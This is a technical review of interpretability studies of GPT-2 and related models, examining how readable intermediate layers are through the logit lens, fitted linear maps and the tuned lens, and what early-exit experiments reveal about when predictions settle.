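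In GPT-2 XL, the fitted map's top-1 agreement was more than 20 percentage points higher than the direct reading's until layer 44. In the early layers, the map matched the final top token at 28% to 45% of positions, so the direct reading must have matched it at fewer than 25%. Agreement can't exceed 100%, so the direct reading must have missed the final top token at more than a fifth of positions at every layer up to about the 44th. The four model sizes gave very similar curves when plotted against relative depth, and layer 44 of 48 in GPT-2 XL corresponds to layer 11 of 12 in the small model.

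These numbers are consistent with the rank plots, because top-1 agreement counts a token ranked second or third as a miss. The texts also differ, and a random position in an isolated sentence usually has less context than one in the middle of an abstract.

Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, applied the lens to the 12-layer GPT-2. In a sentence about Geoffrey Hinton, the correct next token typically became the top prediction around the middle layers, and later layers mostly raised its probability. The correct tokens "in" after "figure" and "of" after "field" were the top predictions from the early layers onward.

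The larger part of the study used questions whose answer was in one of several documents in the input. For each question, Kongmanee recorded the layer at which the correct token first ranked highest and the layer from which it stayed there. The correct token usually first ranked highest in the middle or later layers, but it could lose that rank in a subsequent layer. The average gap between the two recorded layers was widest when the relevant document was in the middle of the input rather than at either end. Kongmanee interprets the gap as extra refinement, but part of it could also be noise, because a single chance match at an early layer counts as the first correct reading.

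In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) instead measured how often the lens's top token was the word that actually came next. They used 1,000 short children's stories to compare GPT-2 small with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model that starts from every other layer of GPT-2 small and learns to imitate its output. They report only differences and ratios between the two models, but we can calculate approximate accuracies from these. For example, DistilGPT-2's matching layer was 1.35 times as accurate as GPT-2's layer 8, a difference of 6.8 percentage points, so GPT-2's accuracy at that layer was about 0.068 / 0.35, or 19%.

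| Layer in GPT-2 small | Accuracy | Matching layer in DistilGPT-2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0 | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 1 | 7% |
| 4 | 7% | 2 | 9% |
| 6 | 11% | 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 19% | 4 | 26% |

At the last layer, the two models are so close that, because of rounding, GPT-2's figure could be anywhere from 16% to 26%. That seems low for a complete model with a perplexity of 11.5 on these stories, so the trend across layers is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

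An accuracy of 4% is about what you would get by always guessing the same token. "The" alone makes up 4% to 5% of the tokens in English Wikipedia, according to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025). Token frequencies are somewhat different in children's stories, but direct readings of GPT-2 small's first few layers are evidently of little use for predicting the next token.

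The comparison with DistilGPT-2 also suggests that readability depends heavily on how many layers are left. At layer 4, DistilGPT-2's reading is almost four times as accurate as GPT-2 small's. DistilGPT-2 has only one layer after that, while GPT-2 small has seven.

### Gains, biases and common words

Some of these results depend on what the final LayerNorm contributes. Let $n$ be a hidden state after normalization, $\gamma$ the learned gains, $b$ the learned biases and $w_i$ the vector of token $i$ in the output matrix. The full logit lens gives token $i$ the score

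$$z_i = (\gamma \odot n)\cdot w_i + b\cdot w_i$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The term $b\cdot w_i$ doesn't depend on the state, so the lens adds the same list of 50,257 scores to every reading at every layer.

In GPT-2 small, this list favours common words. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.78 between $b\cdot w_i$ and word frequency (*Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, 2023). They also removed $b$ from each size of GPT-2 and measured how far the model's average prediction differed from the word frequencies in its training data.

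| Size | KL from word frequencies, with $b$ | Without $b$ | Perplexity with $b$ | Without $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

The bias $b$ is essential in GPT-2 small but nearly dispensable in XL. nostalgebraist left it out, which probably changed the XL plots very little and means that $b$ can't be the source of the sensible words in them. It is more likely to have affected the results for GPT-2 small, because the studies by Kongmanee and by Faumi and Sumanathilaka both apply the full final LayerNorm, including $b$. The early correct guesses "in" and "of" in the Hinton sentence are the kind of word that the constant list favours.

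Kobayashi and colleagues didn't test the gains, but leaving them out can change the top token. Suppose the score for "mat" equals one coordinate of the normalized state, 1.0, and the score for "moon" equals another, 0.9. "Mat" scores higher without gains, but if the gains on those coordinates are 1 and 2, "moon" scores higher, by 1.8 to 1.0. The same gains apply at every layer, so omitting them doesn't favour one depth over another in any obvious way. But if we also omit them at the last layer, the top row of the grid is no longer exactly GPT-2's output.

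Another distortion works in the opposite direction, toward rare tokens. Gupta and colleagues sorted the lens's top tokens by how common they are in Wikipedia, and in the early layers most were outside the 1,000 most common. They report this result without singling out GPT-2, one of the four models they studied. They think the lens fails to decode these layers and so returns more or less arbitrary tokens, which are usually rare because most of the vocabulary is rare. This fits nostalgebraist's remark that very early readings in GPT-2 are often odd words such as "Garland".

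Belrose and colleagues measure such distortions by averaging a layer's readings over many texts and comparing the result with the average final prediction. If the lens gives some tokens too little probability on average, we can predict which way later readings will move without looking at the text. They published this measurement for GPT-Neo-2.7B, not GPT-2, and found a mismatch of 4 to 5 bits in most layers. Part of the shift from nonsense to plausible words that nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2 may likewise come from the distortion fading with depth, with some of the information already present in the state at earlier layers.

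A simple control would be to apply the lens to a hidden state from an unrelated text and see how high the original text's final top token ranks. That rank would not be due to the original text.

### How deep direct readability goes

At every layer of GPT-2 XL up to about the 44th, there must be at least 20% of positions where the fitted map finds the final top token and the output matrix alone doesn't. Those positions count against direct readability under the test set out earlier.

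This evidence is less clear for the early layers. When Gupta and colleagues used trained translators instead of the plain lens, the top tokens in the early layers of GPT-2 XL and the other models were mostly among the ten most common in the language. Some of the fitted map's advantage in these layers may therefore come from general token frequencies rather than from decoding the state. This explanation is much less convincing at layer 40, where the state should already reflect most of the context and a good reading has to depend on it.

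These readings therefore support direct readability in a strict sense only for the last few layers of GPT-2 XL. From roughly the middle of the network upwards, they support a looser version, in which the final token is often among the top candidates but not yet first. The evidence for this looser version comes mostly from nostalgebraist's plots of a few passages. Below the middle, the output matrix recovers traces of the current token and an occasional plausible continuation. The readings don't show whether the rest of the prediction is missing from those layers or present in a form the matrix can't read.

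## How early GPT-2 can stop and still give the same prediction

If GPT-2 has a nearly finished prediction in its middle layers, it should be able to stop there. We can measure this by finding the layer at which the top token stops changing, or by counting how many layers the model can skip while still choosing the same token as the complete model at, say, 95% of positions.

### When the top token stops changing

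Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, speak of saturation when the model's final top token reaches first place and stays there through the last layer. If $t_l$ is the top token read after layer $l$, the saturation layer is the smallest $l$ for which

$$t_l = t_{l+1} = \dots = t_L$$

Suppose the readings in a six-layer model are "the", "mat", "floor", "floor", "mat" and "mat". The final token first appears at layer 2, but the prediction saturates at layer 5, where it stops changing. *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (Shan, Meng and colleagues, 2024) treats the first match as the ideal place to stop. This measure can pick an earlier layer than saturation does because it also counts chance matches.

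Geva and colleagues counted saturation layers in the 24-layer GPT-2 on 10,000 examples from Wikipedia text. Adding up their figures gives the share of positions where the top token has settled by each depth:

| Layer | Settled by this layer |
|---|---|
| 6 | 6% |
| 12 | 12% |
| 18 | 27% |
| 20 | 37% |
| 22 | 51% |
| 23 | 66% |
| 24 | 100% |

Halfway through the network, the top token has settled for good at only about one position in eight. At a third of positions, the last layer still changes it. The average saturation layer is about 19.7, so a rule that always detected when the top token had settled could skip 4.3 of the 24 layers on average, or 18%, without changing any top token.

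These counts come from direct readings, so late saturation may partly reflect an encoding that the output matrix can't read. (The formulas in the paper also omit the final LayerNorm, whose gains and biases can change the top token.)

The layer at which a token settles depends on the context as well as the token. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The final top token is "artist" at two positions in the same text, but it settles at layer 25 at one position and at layer 40 at the other.

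They also found that the second-ranked token tends to settle after the top token, the third-ranked token after that, and so on. In one case, "toy" settled at layer 44, "ball" at 45 and "ribbon" at 46. A settled top token is therefore not enough to make a state logit-compatible, because the rest of the distribution may still be changing. They tested this order only at positions where the top token had settled by 85% of the depth, which would be a little over a third of positions in the 24-layer model, going by the table above.

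Lioubashevski and colleagues repeated the test on an untrained GPT-2 XL with random weights, and the four top-ranked tokens still tended to settle in order. They suggest that the architecture makes the model work on one rank at a time. A simpler explanation is that the gaps between scores tend to be widest at the top of a ranking, so small late updates reorder the lower ranks more easily. Either way, saturation shows that later layers didn't displace a token, which can happen even in a network that hasn't learned to predict anything.

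### Deciding when to stop

A practical method can't use the saturation layer to decide when to stop, because finding that layer requires running all the later ones. It needs a rule that uses only the layers run so far. The simplest is fixed exit, which stops after the same number of layers at every position. Confidence-based exit converts the state to probabilities after each layer and stops once the prediction looks certain enough.

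Yom Din and colleagues tested both on the 24-layer GPT-2. Their confidence rule stops when

$$p_1 - p_2 > 0.9\lambda + 0.1\,e^{-4i/N}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest probabilities in the early reading, $i$ is the position in the text and $N$ is the average length of the input up to the tested positions. The setting $\lambda$ controls how cautious the rule is. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the required gap is 0.55 at the very start of a text and falls to about 0.45 by position $N$.

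In the example "The cat sat on the", early state B gives "mat" 0.96 and every other word 0.01, a gap of 0.95, so the model would stop. Early state A gives "floor" 0.40 and "mat" 0.35, a gap of only 0.05, so the model would continue. Both choices are right here, but the rule doesn't check the later layers, and a confident early prediction can be wrong.

Yom Din and colleagues varied $\lambda$ and recorded the average number of layers used and the share of positions where the early top token matched the complete model's. At 95% agreement, the results were:

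| How the rule reads the state | Layers saved | Share of the 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | about 1.4 | 5.9% |
| Through a fitted linear map to the last layer | about 3.3 | 13.8% |

Confidence-based exit did better than fixed exit with either reading. In the saturation counts, the top token read from unchanged states had already settled at 66% of positions with one layer left to run. Skipping only the last layer at every position would therefore give the final top token 66% of the time, far short of 95%.

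### What the small savings mean

The top token settles earlier than the saving of 1.4 layers suggests. If we knew exactly when to stop, we could save about 4.3 layers using the unchanged states and always get the same top token as the full model. (The two figures come from different samples of Wikipedia text.) Much of the gap comes from the difficulty of recognizing when a prediction has settled, so it is weak evidence about how the layers encode that prediction.

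The fitted map lets GPT-2 stop a further 1.9 layers earlier at the same level of agreement, which is more evidence against the idea that the output matrix can read the layers directly. But the gain is modest, since GPT-2 still runs an average of 20.7 layers before it stops, and an encoding that a linear map would fix can't explain most of them.

The results are therefore evidence against the idea that the middle layers usually hold a nearly final prediction, at least if "nearly final" means having the same top token as the output. They are compatible with nostalgebraist's rank plots, where the token GPT-2 finally predicted often ranked near the top but not yet first.

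An average saving of 3.3 layers could also come from different patterns. GPT-2 might skip three or four layers at every position, or skip 13 layers at a quarter of positions and none at the rest. The second pattern would mean that some predictions are finished by the middle of the network.

The 95% figure needs similar care because it includes positions that run through all the layers, which automatically agree with the complete model. If only 20% of positions stop early, the 5% that disagree are all among them, so a quarter of the early exits give a different prediction from the complete model.

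### Early guesses that later layers replace

Gupta and colleagues found the very common tokens in the early layers with the tuned lens, a translator trained to match the model's final output distribution. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed nearly 80% of the first-layer predictions that were among these ten tokens, and almost all of those outside the 1,000 most common.

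They report a similar trend for GPT-2 XL, and that later layers replace roughly 60% to 80% of early top guesses overall. So a guess of "the" at layer 1 sometimes matches the final prediction, but mostly because "the" is so often right.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the lens itself is biased towards common words by retraining it for Pythia-6.9B with the influence of "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers, so its weight in the lens's training doesn't fully explain the early predictions.

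They also found early progress that exact agreement doesn't measure. On multiple-choice questions, the models first moved the valid answers to the top of the ranking, usually within the first half of the layers, and chose between them later. To check this without the lens, they took the state from a question about whether a text was positive or negative and put it into the same layer while the model answered a question with options A to D. The model still answered with one of the letters when they replaced the state in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they replaced it in a late one.

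In GPT-2 XL, this switch happened at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked only valid options at the top. The lens reading therefore predicted the model's behavior, which is better evidence than agreement alone. This result also suggests that GPT-2 XL can determine the type of answer well before the answer itself.

### Easy words and hard words

GPT-2 XL tends to predict easy tokens at earlier layers than hard ones. Gupta and colleagues found that articles, prepositions and punctuation became the top prediction earlier than nouns, verbs and adjectives. The later pieces of a name were also easier than the first, since "York" and "City" are fairly obvious after "New".

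*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project at the University at Buffalo, shows how this affects an average. The detailed figures are for Qwen3-0.6B, a newer model with 28 layers. Rathi also defines saturation differently, as the first layer at which the rank of the actual next word stays exactly the same for five layers, even if that rank is poor. The simulation stops at this layer and compares the prediction with the complete model's.

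| Word type in Qwen3-0.6B | Agreement | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 84.6% | 21.2% |
| Prepositions | 96.2% | 10.9% |
| Verbs | 98.7% | 0.8% |
| Proper nouns | 100% | 0% |
| All words | 95.7% | 5.1% |

Proper nouns have perfect agreement because the model never stops early on them, so they raise the average without showing that any prediction was ready early. Stopping early saves much more computation on conjunctions, but it changes more than one in seven of their predictions.

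For GPT-2 small, Rathi reports only how closely its profile across word types and depths matches Qwen's. The cosine similarity averages 0.897, with 0.997 for conjunctions and 0.799 for verbs. This is weak evidence that the same order holds in GPT-2, because two profiles that both change steadily with depth can have a high cosine similarity regardless of word type. Gupta and colleagues' result is more direct evidence.

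The order isn't universal either, because which tokens are easy depends on the task. When Shan and colleagues had Llama 2 translate German into English, nouns first matched the final output around layer 20, and determiners and punctuation only around layers 26 and 27. Perhaps the German sentence largely determines the nouns but leaves more choice in the determiners and punctuation.

### Agreement and correctness

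Agreement with the last layer is the right measure of whether an early layer has already reached the model's final prediction, but it doesn't measure whether that prediction is correct. An early layer can make the same mistake as the complete model, or predict the right token when the complete model doesn't.

Stopping early can make many answers wrong even when token-level agreement with the full model is very high. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) let newer models stop at half depth when a fitted reading was confident. Qwen2.5-7B answered all 60 arithmetic problems correctly when it ran every layer, but only 12 with early exit. Yet 87.4% of the tokens produced by early exit were among the full model's likely predictions. A typical answer had about 200 tokens, and perhaps five of them contained the result, so errors in those five barely affected the average.

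Perplexity, which scores predictions against the real text, can mislead in the other direction. *ADEPT* (Yoo, Malla and colleagues, 2026) appears to show that GPT-2 XL can skip many layers, but a trained network with 184 million parameters predicts the final state after the model stops. The model stops once its state points in nearly the same direction as the sum of the earlier states, each scaled to length 1. This rule avoids the output matrix because reading probabilities in GPT-2 XL takes about 161 million operations per token, more than the 119 million needed to run a whole layer. A method that uses the output matrix to check the model's confidence after every layer can therefore lose the computation it saves by skipping layers.

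On Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, Yoo and colleagues tested the method both on the original GPT-2 XL and on a copy that they had first trained further on the same kind of text:

| Computation saved | Perplexity, original model | Perplexity, further-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None (without the method) | 35.8 | 13.9 |
| 1% | 25.9 | 13.1 |
| 5% | 27.9 | 14.6 |
| 10% | 29.9 | 16.0 |
| 20% | 33.9 | 19.3 |

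With the original model, the method saves 20% and still improves the perplexity. Most of that improvement already appears at a saving of 1%, so skipping layers can't plausibly explain it. The added network learned from the true next tokens, so it could adapt to the text while the original model couldn't. Once GPT-2 XL could also adapt to the text, the method matched its perplexity at a saving of only 3%, or about 1.4 of 48 layers. The added network is also nonlinear, so even a large saving wouldn't have shown that the layers share a space.

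### The states that later tokens need

When GPT-2 generates text, stopping early for one token can also affect later tokens. Attention at each layer uses keys and values, which are vectors the layer computes from the state it receives at each position. If GPT-2 stops at layer 12 for "cat", layer 20 has no key or value for "cat", so a later token that runs through all the layers can't attend to "cat" at layer 20.

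Yom Din and colleagues measured a single position per sentence, so their savings don't account for this extra computation. Their 95% match rate also applies to one prediction at a time. If each token had an independent 95% chance of matching, a 20-token continuation would have about a 36% chance of matching completely. Kaplan saw errors build up when generating every token from a fitted reading of layer 12 in a 24-layer Qwen model. The text typically stayed coherent for about eight tokens.

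A common fix is to copy the exit layer's state to each skipped layer, which then computes its keys and values from the copy. This partly tests whether layers are interchangeable, because after an exit at layer 12, for example, layer 20 has to use layer 12's state. Shan and colleagues tried this in a version of Llama 2 trained for early exit. The model translated a short sentence correctly, but with longer ones it tended to repeat itself and fail to stop.

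Yoo and colleagues instead give every skipped layer the predicted final state. Producing the extra keys and values adds little computation. If all tokens stop at layer 38 of GPT-2 XL, it reduces the saving from 19.7% to 18.1%. The late layers can evidently use some input from the wrong depth, since perplexity doesn't rise drastically. But the further-trained model's perplexity still rises from 13.9 to 19.3 at a saving of 20%. That increase includes both the damage from substituted keys and values and the errors of the early predictions themselves.

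## Fitted linear maps from earlier layers to the last

Applying GPT-2's output matrix to a hidden state reliably gives the final prediction only near the end of the network. In 2023, two groups tested how much more of that prediction they could recover from earlier layers by fitting a linear map for each layer and applying it before the output matrix. Yom Din and colleagues fitted their maps by regression, while Belrose and colleagues trained theirs to match the model's output probabilities. Both kinds of map recover much more of the prediction than the output matrix does alone. The reason is less clear, because a map could be undoing a change of coordinates or predicting what the skipped layers would have computed.

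### Fitting a map by regression

Yom Din and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 9,000 random sentences from Wikipedia. In each sentence they picked one random position and saved its hidden state after every layer. For each pair of layers $l < m$, they then found the matrix $A$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{s}\big\|A\,h_l^{(s)} - h_m^{(s)}\big\|^2$$

where $s$ runs over the sentences. The matrix is the same for every text, works on one position at a time and has no constant term. They tested the maps on 3,000 other sentences.

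The regression estimates 1,600 coefficients for each coordinate of the later state from only 9,000 examples, so a poor score on new sentences may partly reflect a lack of data.

One measure of fit is $r^2$, the share of a coordinate's variance that the prediction accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for a prediction worse than that. Throughout GPT-2, the fitted map had a higher average $r^2$ across coordinates than using the earlier state unchanged as the prediction. The gap was larger in BERT, where the unchanged state failed to approximate the later one for most pairs of layers.

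A low $r^2$ for an earlier state used unchanged as the prediction of a later one can exaggerate how differently the two layers encode information. Suppose a coordinate averages zero and the later layers triple it. The prediction is then off by two thirds of the later value, so $r^2$ is 1 − (2/3)², or about 0.56. But if every coordinate tripled, the final LayerNorm would remove the difference and the logit lens would give the same output for both states. If the later layers add 5 to a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1, $r^2$ falls to −24, although the coordinate still carries the same information.

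### What the maps recover in GPT-2

Up to layer 44 of GPT-2 XL, the maps' top token matches the complete model's far more often than the top token from a direct reading does. In the early layers, the maps' top token matches at 28% to 45% of positions, is among the complete model's top five at 52% to 74%, and is among its top ten at 62% to 82%.

Yom Din and colleagues conclude that early states often approximate the final prediction accurately. The top-ten figures support this only weakly, because a word like "the" is among the ten most probable tokens at many positions in any text. Top-1 agreement is harder to get by guessing common words, but many next words are easy to guess from the current word alone.

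The maps give nearly the same results at the same relative depth in all four sizes of GPT-2, so a map that skips the last six layers of the small model does about as well as one that skips the last 24 layers of XL. This suggests that each layer of the larger model contributes a smaller part of the change in the representation.

Yom Din and colleagues tested whether the maps work on other kinds of text by fitting a second set for the 24-layer GPT-2 on sentences from news articles. The news maps had 5.5% lower top-1 agreement than the Wikipedia maps on Wikipedia text, and the Wikipedia maps did 8% worse than the news maps on news text. These losses are relative and averaged over the layers. For example, an 8% loss from an agreement of 50% is four percentage points.

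In BERT, exchanging the maps changed agreement by only about 1% or less. This may be because the input token at the tested positions in BERT is always the same mask symbol, so a map can't use it to guess the missing word. In GPT-2 the map receives a different current word each time and can learn which words usually follow it, which varies somewhat between news and Wikipedia. The same explanation would fit another difference between the models: the map's agreement was as low as 8% in BERT's first ten layers, but at least 28% in GPT-2's early layers. (The models differ in many other ways, so this is only a hint.)

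### Information that the linear map misses

A linear map from an earlier layer to the last can fail because the earlier representation lacks context or because only a nonlinear function can extract the prediction from it. An experiment by Yom Din and colleagues on the 24-layer GPT-2 helps to distinguish these causes, though its aim was to find out which parts of a block can be replaced with linear maps.

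In one experiment, a fitted matrix that uses only the current position replaced attention in every block after layer $l$, while the MLPs and LayerNorms were kept. No information can move between positions after layer $l$, so the rest of the network becomes a nonlinear function of a single hidden state.

From about layer 7 onwards, the nonlinear function predicted the final top token more often than the direct linear map did. Both methods use only the same state, so that state must contain some information about the final prediction that the linear map misses. This is evidence against strict translatability, which requires that one matrix per layer be enough. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the nonlinear function uses GPT-2's own MLP weights, which were trained on far more text than the 9,000 sentences used to fit the linear map. Fitting the linear map on more data might reduce the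 difference.

Replacing the MLPs or LayerNorms with matrices did more damage than replacing attention. Yom Din and colleagues speculate that GPT-2 often finishes gathering context in the early layers and that late attention matters only in more delicate cases.

They also tried running a few blocks, skipping several with a fitted map, and then running a few more. Some of these schedules predicted the full model's output token more often than a single jump to the last layer did. GPT-2's later blocks can evidently improve the prediction even when their input is a linear estimate of what they usually receive. This supports a limited form of interchangeability, in which a map first converts the state.

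*CAST* (2025) instead fits a matrix to each transition between GPT-2's layers. The remaining error grows steadily with depth, which *CAST* interprets as a sign that deeper layers are less linear. But an error measured as a length would also grow if the hidden states became longer, so it has to be compared with their length.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues build their translator in two steps. They first add a learned constant $b_l$ to the hidden state, to make up for whatever the later layers contribute on average. They then add a learned matrix $A_l$, in case the layers use different coordinates:

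$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

GPT-2's weights, including the output matrix, stay fixed. Training adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimize the average KL divergence between GPT-2's final distribution and the tuned lens's distribution. $A_l$ starts as the identity, so the translator initially leaves the state unchanged. Training runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in total.

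*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), which uses these translators on GPT-2 small and other models, notes that the code computes $h_l + (W_l h_l + b_l)$. The learned part is a correction added to the unchanged state. Training also applies weight decay, which in this form should pull the translator towards the identity.

The regression penalizes errors in every direction of the last state, including directions that hardly affect the prediction. The tuned lens penalizes only errors in the output probabilities, so it should be better at recovering predictions, but its translated state may be quite different from GPT-2's real last state.

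OpenAI never released GPT-2's validation data, so Belrose and colleagues trained and tested on the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. They published the GPT-2 results as curves of perplexity against depth. As in the other model families, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens.

In early layers, a translator could have much lower perplexity than the logit lens without using any information from the hidden state. The logit lens can give nearly all the probability to a wrong token, which makes its perplexity enormous. A translator with $A_l$ set to zero could avoid this by using $b_l$ to predict the same token frequencies at every position. The curves compare the logit lens only with the full translator, so they don't show how much of the improvement $b_l$ alone would achieve.

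Gupta and colleagues checked whether the tuned lens favours common tokens too much. It gave these tokens a probability comparable to the final layer's, even in early layers where they dominated the top predictions. These findings are compatible. If "the" is the next word 5% of the time, a lens with no information about the text can give it a probability of 5% at every position. The average probability is then correct, even though "the" is always the top prediction.

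### Drift, transfer and causal tests in Pythia

Belrose and colleagues base their case for adding a matrix on representational drift. They used Pythia models, not GPT-2, to measure drift, how well translators transfer between layers, and the causal role of the directions a translator uses. The results may also apply to GPT-2, but they don't establish how much its encoding changes between layers.

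One test for drift compared the covariance matrices of the hidden states at every pair of layers in Pythia 12B. A covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. With these removed, similarity falls smoothly with the distance between layers. The covariance often changes sharply at the last layer, the only one whose states normally go to the output matrix.

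Covariances can change between layers without any change in encoding. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 9 and 1 at one layer, and 1 and 9 at a later layer. The cosine similarity of the two covariance matrices is 18/82, or about 0.22. A quarter turn would produce this result, but so would a layer that erased most of the information in the first coordinate and wrote new information to the second, even if each coordinate kept its meaning.

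The transfer test bears more directly on whether layers share an encoding. Belrose and colleagues took the translator for one layer of Pythia 12B, applied it to another layer's states and measured how much the loss rose. The increase was usually modest for nearby layers. Across all pairs, it was generally smaller when the two layers' covariances were more similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Transfer was worse from layers with the outlier dimensions to layers without them than in the opposite direction.

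Nearby layers in Pythia therefore seem to use similar encodings, as we would expect if each layer makes only a small change. However, a translator could also transfer well by predicting the next word from the current one, since the current word can remain in the residual stream for many layers.

Belrose and colleagues ran causal tests of whether the tuned lens uses the same information as the model. They searched for the directions whose removal most affects the lens's output. To remove a direction, they replaced the state's component along it with that component's average over many texts. They then removed the same directions from the state at layer 18 of Pythia 410M and ran the remaining layers. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

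At each layer of Pythia 160M, one experiment replaced the state's components along the ten most important directions with components from another text, and tested whether this changed the early reading and the final prediction in the same way. The changes were more alike in later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These results make it unlikely that the tuned lens relies on information the model doesn't use, but they don't show that the prediction is already present. Suppose the state contains "Barack" and no layer has yet written "Obama". A translator could convert "Barack" to "Obama", and the later layers could do the same. Removing the direction for "Barack" would then lower the probability of "Obama" in both the lens's output and the model's.

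### What a map puts in place of the skipped layers

If $U$ is the sum of all updates after layer $l$, so that $h_L = h_l + U$, the regression's best matrix with unlimited data is

$$A = I + \mathbb{E}\big[U h_l^{\top}\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[h_l h_l^{\top}\big]^{-1}$$

The identity matrix $I$ in the fitted map keeps the current state unchanged, and the rest of the map is the best linear prediction of what the later layers will add. The logit lens sets these later updates to zero. A constant shift replaces them with the same vector for every text, and the tuned lens replaces them with a linear function of the state plus a constant.

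A fitted map always approximates some of what the later layers do, because even a pure change of coordinates has to happen through those layers' updates. The dispute is over whether the updates it predicts only change the coordinates of a next-word prediction that the state already contains, or create a prediction that isn't there yet.

Before any layer has run, a map can only do the second. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) studied bigram predictions, which use only the current token and the frequencies of token pairs. They applied a linear map to the input embeddings of a retrained copy of GPT-2 small, passed the result directly to the output matrix and recorded the surprisal of each actual next token. These surprisals had a correlation of 0.921 with surprisals calculated from real bigram frequencies. Without the map, the correlation was 0.680.

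A matrix between input and output helps because it lets the order of a word pair matter, which GPT-2's shared embedding table alone doesn't. If "Barack" is (1, 0) and "Obama" is (0, 1), then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

sends "Barack" to (0, 1) and "Obama" to (0, 0). "Obama" now scores 1 after "Barack", while "Barack" scores 0 after "Obama".

Chang and Bergen infer that the tuned lens may be too strong a probe, meaning that it can report predictions the model hasn't made. In early layers, the logit lens has the opposite fault and misses predictions the model has made. But Chang and Bergen fitted their linear map to imitate a small part of the network that they had selected for making bigram predictions, so it wasn't a tuned lens. Their result shows what a linear map can do, not what the published translators for GPT-2 do. The result also varies between models, and in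 Pythia 160M the correlation with the map was only 0.615.

### The first block's own conversion

GPT-2 seems to do much of this conversion itself in its first block. Chang and Bergen looked for the smallest set of parameters that could still make bigram predictions with all the others set to zero. In GPT-2 small, about 1% of the parameters outside the embeddings and LayerNorms gave surprisals that correlated with bigram frequencies at 0.952. The first MLP held the largest share of these bigram parameters. Removing the bigram parameters badly damaged the models' predictions, while removing the same number at random had almost no effect.

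They also measured how much rotation a map needs, using the angles of its eigenvalues. The angle is 0 degrees in a direction that the map only stretches and 180 degrees in one that it reverses. These are the median angles in GPT-2 large, for maps fitted on about 128,000 tokens:

| State | Map back to the input embedding | Map to the last hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first block | 0.0° | 70.5° |
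| After the first block | 56.2° | 46.3° |

The first block therefore moves the state away from the current token and towards the form the output matrix uses. This supports nostalgebraist's guess about the sharp jump in the early plots and suggests that converting current words to likely next words explains at least part of it. If the tuned lens shows typical next words after the first block, those words may therefore reflect a prediction GPT-2 has already made.

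The remaining 46.3 degrees are harder to interpret. A large matrix of random numbers would have a median of about 90 degrees, so the map is far from both a random matrix and the identity. But the median counts all 1,280 angles equally, including those for directions in which the states barely vary and the fit is mostly noise. Eigenvalue angles can also be small when a matrix turns some vectors a lot. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 5) and (0, 1) has eigenvalue angles of zero, but it turns (0, 1) by almost 79 degrees, to (5, 1).

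### Separating re-encoding from computation

Restricting what a map can do gives some idea of why it works. For GPT-2 small, the options are:

| Map | Free numbers | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | 768 | Add the later layers' average contribution, including a preference for common tokens |
| Rotation | 294,528 | Turn all states together, keeping their lengths and the angles between them |
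| General matrix | 589,824 | Also stretch, merge or erase directions |

If a constant shift accounted for most of the tuned lens's advantage, we wouldn't need to assume a change of coordinates. The same explanation could also apply to Yom Din and colleagues' maps, even though they have no constant term. If some coordinate has nearly the same large value in every text, a matrix can multiply it by fixed weights and so add nearly the same vector each time.

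A rotation is the natural model of a pure change of coordinates, because the next layer's input weights can absorb it. According to *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026), only the normalization between the state and these weights can prevent this. Without normalization, the weights could absorb any invertible matrix in the same way, so needing more than a rotation doesn't prove that a map computes something new. Invertibility doesn't prove that a map only changes coordinates either, since an invertible matrix can replace words with their likely successors.

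*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses rotations in this way for models that perform logical deduction. It fits the rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, that brings one layer's states closest to another's, and treats the remaining difference as computation. The method assumes that deduction is nonlinear. The corresponding assumption would be wrong for GPT-2, because a linear map can supply many typical next words. A rotation can also learn some word pairs, since it has half as many free parameters as a general matrix.

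A more decisive experiment would test the maps on words they weren't fitted on. We could divide the vocabulary in half, fit all three kinds of map with the same loss at positions where the current token is in the first half, and test them at positions where it is in the second. A change of coordinates applies to every state, so a map that undoes one should work nearly as well on the new words. A map that relies on learned word pairs should do much worse, except where the new words resemble the old ones. Running the same test on the starting state would show how large a drop to expect from word pairs alone.

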